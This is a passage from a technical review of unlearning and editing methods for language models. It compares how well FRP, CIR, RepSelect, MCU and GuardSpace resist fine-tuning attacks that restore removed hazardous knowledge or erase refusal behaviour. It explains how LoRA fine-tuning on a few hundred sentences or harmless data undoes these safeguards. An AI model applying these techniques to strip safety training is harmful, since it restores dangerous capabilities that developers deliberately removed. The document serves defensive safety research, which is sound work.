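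One reader of the post suggested that random birthdays are easy to delete because they are isolated facts that the model has to memorise separately. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events are also fairly isolated, yet those came back. He thinks it more likely that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Evidence from one dataset isn't conclusive, but this result is a reason for caution about TOFU, whose invented authors a model also learns through fine-tuning. A method could pass a relearning test on TOFU and still fail on knowledge from pre-training.

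### Why the form of a sentence matters

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data can accidentally restore the removed knowledge, which researchers call benign relearning. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that the effect depends mainly on how close the data is in topic to what was removed. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, for example, fine-tuning on descriptions of Harry Potter restored more of it than general text about wizards did, and meaningless filler restored the least.

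Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with that comparison. The datasets differed in size, so one pass through a larger dataset gave the model more training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and compared the highest scores, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

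They then used TOFU to separate the effect of topic from that of sentence form. They made Llama 2 7B forget ten authors and tested whether fine-tuning would make it give their full names again. A typical question asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other used the same wording as the test questions to ask for the full names of other authors.

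With all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tried, fine-tuning on questions about other people's names restored more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, even though they contained the forgotten names in full. A few updates on other authors' names brought the forgotten names back, and the model could not have learned them from that data because they did not appear in it.

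An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" contains a standard opening and a name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning raised the loss more on the opening than on the name. Fine-tuning on similar sentences brings the name back by making the opening likely again. When the researchers reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, the two losses rose more evenly and the names no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps.

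Two other results from the same study matter for open models. Models trained to refuse were far more vulnerable to this kind of fine-tuning than models that had gone through unlearning, which supports treating refusal as suppression. LoRA also restored the forgotten names faster and more fully than training all the weights did, so an accidental recovery doesn't require much computing power.

### Can fine-tuning undo subtraction or projection?

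Subtracting a task vector is exactly reversible for anyone who has the vector. If θ_new = θ₀ − λτ, then

θ_new + λτ = θ₀.

In the two-weight example, adding τ = (1, −2) back to the edited weights (2, 7) restores (3, 5). Because τ is the weight change that taught the behaviour, adding it back may supply the knowledge again, so the restoration does not prove that the knowledge stayed in the edited model.

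Someone without τ can still move the weights back towards the original by fine-tuning on the removed data. Let L_A be the loss on the behaviour that subtraction removed. If moving a little way back along τ would lower this loss, then τ · ∇L_A(θ_new) is negative. A gradient step changes the weights by −η∇L_A(θ_new), and

τ · (−η∇L_A(θ_new)) > 0,

so the step has a component along τ. It reverses part of the subtraction, although it may also move the weights in other directions.

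Fine-tuning a model after subtracting a task vector may recover knowledge that is still there or teach it again, depending on how much the subtraction removed. After subtraction, CLIP could still tell handwritten digits apart, so fine-tuning would only have to reconnect each digit with its name.

Projection is different because it can destroy information within a layer. Suppose u is an output direction of length 1, and a developer removes it by setting

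W′ = (I − uuᵀ)W.

Then uᵀW′ = 0, so the layer's output has no component along u. Many matrices W would give the same W′, so nobody can recover the original W from W′ alone.

But the projection does not restrict later training. For inputs x with error signals e, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by ΔW = −η Σ exᵀ, and therefore

uᵀ(W′ + ΔW) = −η Σ (uᵀe)xᵀ.

If the errors have a component along u, the step adds that direction back to the layer, unless the contributions of different inputs cancel. For example, let u = (0, 1), x = (1, 0), e = (0.5, −1) and η = 0.1. After one step, the layer's output for x has a component of 0.1 along u, up from zero. The new weights may differ from the original ones, but if other layers still hold the fact, the model may recover it anyway.

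Null-space unlearning methods such as UUE restrict the input side instead, which could offer some protection against benign relearning. Plain gradient descent changes weights only along the directions its inputs use, so fine-tuning on text that resembles the retain set should leave most of the forgetting update in place. In the TOFU experiment, the questions that restored the forgotten names were about retained authors, which is the kind of data null-space unlearning should protect against.

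This protection can fail for the same reasons that AlphaEdit's edits can fade, especially with LoRA, which was also the faster way to restore the forgotten names. Fine-tuning on the removed data would bypass the constraint completely, because the method could only have worked if those inputs had some component in the permitted directions.

Published scores mostly don't show whether knowledge removed by these methods returns after later fine-tuning. None of the 12 methods in TRIAGE subtracts a task vector or uses a null-space constraint, and Belieni and colleagues did not test relearning for COP. Cai and colleagues' TOFU results for PerTA, where its gains over other methods were largest when there was more to forget, describe the model immediately after unlearning. The main scores for Unmerge, NSRU and ZeroUnlearn do too. NSRU resisted hostile prompts, which is encouraging, but BLADE also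 resisted them and still lost most of its score after one pass over the forget set.

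## What makes an edit or a removal harder to undo?

The directions a weight change affects seem to matter more than its size. Removed knowledge returns more slowly when the change avoids the directions in which a model's internal representations vary most, because later fine-tuning repairs those directions first. Almost all the evidence for this comes from unlearning, and the fact that AlphaEdit's edits fade seems to contradict it. A developer can also make removals and edits harder to undo by constraining later training, but only if whoever does that training cooperates.

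### How far the weights move

The simplest measure is the distance between the new weights and the original ones, ‖θ_new − θ₀‖. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which argues that removed knowledge is harder to recover if unlearning moves the weights farther from the original model.

Even a very large change to the weights has no effect if no input has a component in that direction, so the distance the weights moved can't show whether they moved in a useful direction.

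Chen and colleagues showed that a large weight change with no recovery after fine-tuning can look like robust unlearning even when the model has forgotten almost nothing. They added random noise to every feed-forward weight of Qwen2.5 14B, which moved the model a distance of 404, compared with 443 for their own unlearning method. The noisy model still scored 56.2% on the cyber questions in WMDP, compared with 58.3% for the original. Fine-tuning on retain data then lowered its score to 53.5%, so no knowledge came back, but the noise had removed very little that could be recovered.

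In their work on image models, Siddiqui and colleagues measured distance and also how much the loss rises along the straight line between the original weights and the unlearned ones. Chen and colleagues applied this second measure to 42 unlearned models on TOFU and found zero rise for all of them, so the measure could not rank the models.

### Which weights move

Chen and colleagues propose a score called FRAG (Forget–Retain Alignment Gap), which checks whether unlearning changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Let fⱼ and rⱼ be the typical size of a layer's input j on forget data and on retain data. Each weight then gets two importance values:

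Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| fⱼ / rⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ / fⱼ.

If D holds the squared change to each weight, the score is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is four times as active on forget data as on retain data, and the ratio is reversed for the second weight's input, so F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of about 0.94, changing both equally gives 0, and changing only the second gives about −0.94. Doubling the size of a change doesn't affect its FRAG.

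Plain gradient descent changes a weight only if its input is active on the training data, so fine-tuning on retain data should leave most of a high-scoring change in place. This protection weakens when the attacker also has the forget data, so FRAG's main test used both datasets.

That test covered 30 unlearned models, made by applying five methods to Llama-3.2 1B and 3B with three sizes of TOFU forget set. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model for one pass and measured how much its extraction strength on the forgotten authors rose. FRAG's rank correlation with this rise was −0.78 and distance's was −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect prediction.

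FRAG's advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's scores for individual models gives exactly the reported values for distance, but only about −0.6 for FRAG. Without the models made by the pruning method that uses the same importance values as FRAG, the paper reports −0.74, but the individual scores give about −0.3. Rounding in the published scores is too small to explain the gap.

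FRAG also mostly separates methods that prune weights from methods that train them. Among methods that train weights, its ranking can be backwards. In the 1B model, RMU had the highest average FRAG of these methods but regained the most knowledge, while NPO had the lowest and regained the least. Chen and colleagues say that FRAG distinguishes these methods from one another only coarsely.

### Pruning the weights that matter for forgetting

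Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP) sets about 3% of the feed-forward weights to zero. In each row of a weight matrix, it picks large weights that rank high in F and low in R. The table shows results for the 1B model on TOFU after fine-tuning on both the forget and retain sets, except for utility, which is measured before fine-tuning. Selective Pruning, an earlier method, removes whole neurons.

| Method | Extraction strength, before → after fine-tuning | Model utility |
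|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.105 → 0.742 | 0.561 |
| NPO | 0.126 → 0.331 | 0.487 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.124 → 0.237 | 0.486 |
| FRP, weak protection of retained knowledge | 0.055 → 0.104 | 0.384 |
| FRP, stronger protection | 0.099 → 0.201 | 0.494 |

FRP's most durable setting reduced the model's utility by more than a third. The second FRP setting is the fairest to compare with NPO because their utility is nearly the same, and it regained half as much as NPO did.

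FRP also greatly reduced general performance in Qwen2.5 14B. It lowered accuracy on the hazardous cyber questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU hardly affected MMLU, but fine-tuning on retain data raised the RMU model's cyber score from 47.9% to 55.2%, while the FRP model's fell slightly, to 41.7%.

FRP delays recovery but does not prevent it. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model on both sets for ten passes, extraction strength rose from 0.062 to 0.752, compared with 0.820 for NPO. Some of this increase was new learning, because a model that had never seen the forgotten authors reached 0.365 after the same training.

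### Filtering the update

A single weight takes part in many features, so selecting individual weights to change is a coarse method. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, select directions instead.

In Llama-3.2 1B, ordinary unlearning of "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly by one measure. A model can become less likely to answer "Paris" by losing the fact about France, the meaning of "capital", or the knowledge that the word "is" calls for an answer. The last two are easy to repair because so many other texts use them.

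Each gradient step, −η Σ exᵀ, combines inputs x with their error signals e. CIR removes the dominant components, the directions with the most variation, from both vectors before multiplying them. For the inputs, this gives

x_pure = x′ − Σ (x′ · vᵢ)vᵢ,

where the vᵢ are the dominant components and x′ is the input after removing its part along the average input. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the error signals, leaving thousands of other directions available.

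For example, suppose the forget input is (5, 1), a retain input is (5, 0), and the dominant direction is (1, 0). For simplicity, this example omits the averages and the filtering of the error signal. An ordinary step shifts the output for the forget input by 26 units (5 × 5 + 1 × 1) and the output for the retain input by 25 (5 × 5). After filtering, the forget input becomes (0, 1), and the shifts are 1 and 0. The filtered step is much weaker, but it changes only the forget input's output, so the developer can make the step larger without changing the retain input's output.

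AlphaEdit also removes heavily used directions from an update, but it computes them from a general sample of text, while CIR uses the forget set and removes far fewer directions.

Sondej and Yang combine CIR with a loss called MLP Breaking. This loss trains the model to make a feed-forward block's output h perpendicular to its original value h₀, by reducing h · h₀ to zero. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, they stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model for 100 passes on some of the unlearned facts and tested it on others, as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test.

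After this attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best competing method on the biology questions and 30 times on the cyber questions, even though the competitors were allowed 30 times as much damage. The ratios are this large mainly because the competitors' effect had almost vanished. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means the best competitor's remaining reduction on the biology questions was at most about 1.25 points.

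Sondej and Yang also compared 50 unlearning runs and found that forgetting generally survived the attack if it was achieved before the loss on retain data rose by 0.1%, and was usually reversible if it was achieved later. This would explain why methods that were allowed to lose 5% of retained accuracy failed the relearning test. But they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so it may not apply to other models or data.

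### RepSelect

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) extends this approach. Its method collects the gradient for the whole forget set, filters it and changes the weights in a single step. It shrinks the dominant directions instead of deleting them.

Singular value decomposition splits this gradient into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. RepSelect takes the 512 strongest pairs and multiplies both directions in each pair by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the pair's singular value and λ_min is the smallest of the 512. Suppose three pairs have strengths 10, 5 and 1. Scaling the input directions makes all three strengths equal to 1. Scaling the output directions as well makes them 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so the pair that was strongest in the original gradient becomes the weakest.

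Harmful behaviour may not appear in a model's ordinary representations, in which case there is nothing to filter. RepSelect therefore trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to make the behaviour appear, then discards the adapter after calculating the update.

Sondej and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 16 billion weights on hazardous biology, hazardous cyber knowledge, facts about real people, support for animal abuse, and sycophancy. They avoided TOFU because facts learned through fine-tuning may be unusually easy to delete. They stopped every method at the same small amount of damage to ordinary text. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answer after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competitor did.

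The results for knowledge are much stronger than those for harmful tendencies. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the right answer to the biology questions was 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 during the attack. For animal abuse, the attack raised the probability per token from 0.128 to 0.178, only about 13% below the level without unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction at every token makes a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the figure applies to one exact wording and a model can give a harmful reply in many others.

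An attacker who knows how RepSelect works might aim at the directions it changed. When Sondej and colleagues filtered the attacker's updates the same way they filtered their own, the attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning in all four tests. This fits the idea that the little-used directions give fine-tuning too weak a signal.

Sondej and colleagues' explanation for why RepSelect works is partly supported. After they simulated an attack on Llama, 34% of the weight change they analysed lay in the 50 strongest forget directions. The figure was 33% to 41% for four standard unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect, so the standard methods do seem to change the weights in much the same directions as the attack. But Sondej and colleagues also say that the strongest directions are not specific to the forget set, and their own measurements suggest otherwise. Variance on the forget set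 was about four times that on the retain set along the strongest directions, and only 1.3 to 1.4 times along the weakest.

More convincing evidence comes from a direct test that confined the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Updates to the weaker bands generally caused more forgetting and less recovery, though in one test with Qwen, updates to the stronger bands caused more forgetting at first.

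The version they now recommend takes the directions from the retain set and divides by the squares of the singular values. When they used squares in both cases, taking the directions from the retain set instead of the forget set lowered the answer probability after relearning from 37.5% to 23.8% on facts about real people in Qwen3.5 9B. The calculation approximates

ΔW ∝ C_e⁻¹ G C_x⁻¹,

where G is the forget gradient, and C_x and C_e record how heavily the retain data use each input direction and each error direction. ROME protects old facts with the same kind of factor, C⁻¹, on the input side. A filter that protects retained knowledge therefore also appears to make forgetting last longer.

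### Why common directions recover first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a formula for how quickly each direction recovers:

recovered fraction ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T).

Here σ² is how much the representations vary along the direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and c is a constant that depends partly on the learning rate.

The formula follows from gradient descent on a single linear layer. Suppose unlearning adds a change Δ to the weights, and an attacker trains the layer to reproduce its original outputs. If the attacker's inputs have variance σ² along some direction, each step with learning rate η multiplies the part of Δ along that direction by 1 − ησ². After T steps, a fraction (1 − ησ²)ᵀ of that part remains, which is close to exp(−ησ²T) when ησ² is small.

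If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, training that recovers 99% of the change in the first direction recovers about 4.5% in the second. Doubling the number of training steps raises these figures to 99.99% and 8.8%. The attacker needs 100 times as many steps to recover 99% in the second direction.

Unlearning by gradient descent is uneven for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues also find that the squared movement along a direction is roughly proportional to σ², so ordinary unlearning puts most of its change where an attacker can reverse it fastest. In their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning changed the dominant components most, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The pattern held for five other unlearning methods and when LoRA replaced full fine-tuning.

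The formula assumes that the weight changes are small, that the attacker's data vary in the same directions as the forget set, and that training uses plain gradient descent. AdamW and LoRA can both change the weights in directions in which the inputs hardly vary, so they could reverse a change in a minor component faster than the formula predicts.

### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues use this result in Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Unlike CIR, which filters the update, MCU removes the average representation and the leading dominant components before calculating the loss, so the loss can fall only if the minor components change. With MLP Breaking, for example, the filtered output has to become perpendicular to the filtered original output.

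The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions. The relearning attack trained the model on 80% of the unlearned facts, and the scores are for the other 20%. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
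| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU helped only a little on its own, but adding it to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6% (guessing would score 25%). The models started from different levels of forgetting, so Xiao and colleagues also compared versions with almost equal accuracy before relearning. MCU still lowered accuracy after relearning, from 38.9% to 32.6%.

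SAM did better than MCU here, which the paper reports only in its appendix. MCU did better on the biology questions (26.4% compared with SAM's 31.4%) and on a set of historical dates (30.9% compared with 36.9%). Choosing directions is therefore not the only way to make forgetting last, although SAM's best results also came in combination with CIR.

The strongest evidence for the explanation comes from a control experiment in which Xiao and colleagues replaced the 32 leading directions that MCU removes with 32 random ones or with the next 32 in order of variance. Accuracy after relearning was 37.6% and 36.9%, respectively, about the same as without MCU, so the benefit depends on which directions are removed. They also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's internal representations. This attack raised accuracy to 35.8% with CIR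 alone and to 28.7% with MCU added.

These differences come from small tests, since a fifth of the 203 cyber questions is about 40 and a fifth of the 144 biology questions is about 30. MCU can also make a removal easier to undo. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 36.7% when MCU removed only two directions, compared with 29.7% without MCU and 24% to 26% when it removed between 4 and 32.

### Why do AlphaEdit's edits fade?

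LoRA fine-tuning removed most of AlphaEdit's edits from Llama 2, although the recovery formula suggests that they should be very durable because they lie in little-used directions. Three differences between editing and unlearning may explain this mismatch.

An edit works only if the model keeps producing one particular answer, so fine-tuning can break it without overwriting the edited weights, by shifting the key or changing a later layer. A removal only has to stop the model from giving the old answer, and most random disturbances would leave it in place because few of them would restore the missing fact. The formula describes how fast training reverses a weight change, so it doesn't cover an edit that stops working while its weight change remains.

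How hard a change is to undo may depend on which data define its directions and which data the model is later trained on. AlphaEdit's free directions are those that a large sample of Wikipedia text hardly uses. MCU removes at most 32 of the 4,096 directions in a layer's output and leaves the rest available, including many that ordinary text uses, so its "minor" components are defined much more loosely than a null space. The editing tests then trained on 170,000 general questions, while the relearning attacks used a few hundred sentences on the forgotten topic. A long run on broad data has more chances to shift keys and alter later layers.

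Fine-tuning can change a model's answer in many ways that undo an edit but not a removal. For example, one model was edited to give the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace as "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris", and after fine-tuning it answered "London". The edit had failed, but the same answer would have counted as a success if the aim had been to remove "Paris".

The results are therefore compatible, but they don't show that AlphaEdit's edits would last longer if it used CIR's or MCU's directions. An edit that depends on a small part of its key disturbs other facts very little, but that dependence may also make the edit fragile.

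### Constraining the later training

A developer who controls the later fine-tuning can protect chosen outputs directly. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a chatbot's refusals, which fine-tuning often weakens even when the new data are harmless.

Their method, GuardSpace, runs harmful prompts through the original model and records the inputs X to each linear layer. It then builds a projection matrix P onto the null space of those inputs and places it inside the LoRA correction, so that the layer's weights are

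W′ + BAP.

Since PX = 0, the correction has no effect on the recorded inputs, whatever values training gives to A and B. For example, if the recorded input is (1, 0, 0) and A has the single row (1, 1, 2), then AP is (0, 1, 2), and its product with the input is zero. The projection stays in place throughout training, so using LoRA and AdamW doesn't change this.

The protection also extends to later layers. If the first layer's output for a recorded prompt stays the same, the next layer receives the same input, and so on through the network. AlphaEdit lacks this property because its edits to one layer can change the keys of the next.

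The null space is probably approximate here too. Zhang and colleagues built P from 520 prompts. Even if the prompts were short, they would supply more token vectors than the 4,096 input directions in many of Llama 2's layers, so few directions are likely to be completely unused. The guarantee also applies only to the recorded prompts, and protection against new prompts depends on how similar their representations are to those of the recorded prompts.

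GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts, instead of from zero. These results are for Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning on school maths problems. The harmful score is the share of replies to new malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. AsFT, the strongest competitor, penalises updates in harmful directions.

| Training method | Harmful score | Maths accuracy |
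|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |
| GuardSpace without the projection | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace with an ordinary LoRA start | 5.2% | 26.2% |

The projection provides nearly all the protection and barely lowers accuracy on the new task. When a fifth of the training data consisted of unsafe examples, the harmful score was 2.4%, compared with 60.0% for LoRA. The number of protected prompts mattered more. The score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled at about 4% to 6% with more than 220.

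The same approach could protect an edit or a removal. A developer would build P from the inputs for the edited subjects or the forget set, so that later training could not change the model's response to them. COP already does something similar between successive deletion requests. But protecting more inputs leaves fewer directions for learning anything new.

GuardSpace suits a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on the company's servers, because the company runs the training and can keep the projection P in place even if a customer uploads harmful data. It can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. P is part of the training procedure, so an attacker can leave it out and use ordinary LoRA, which raised the harmful score to 56%.
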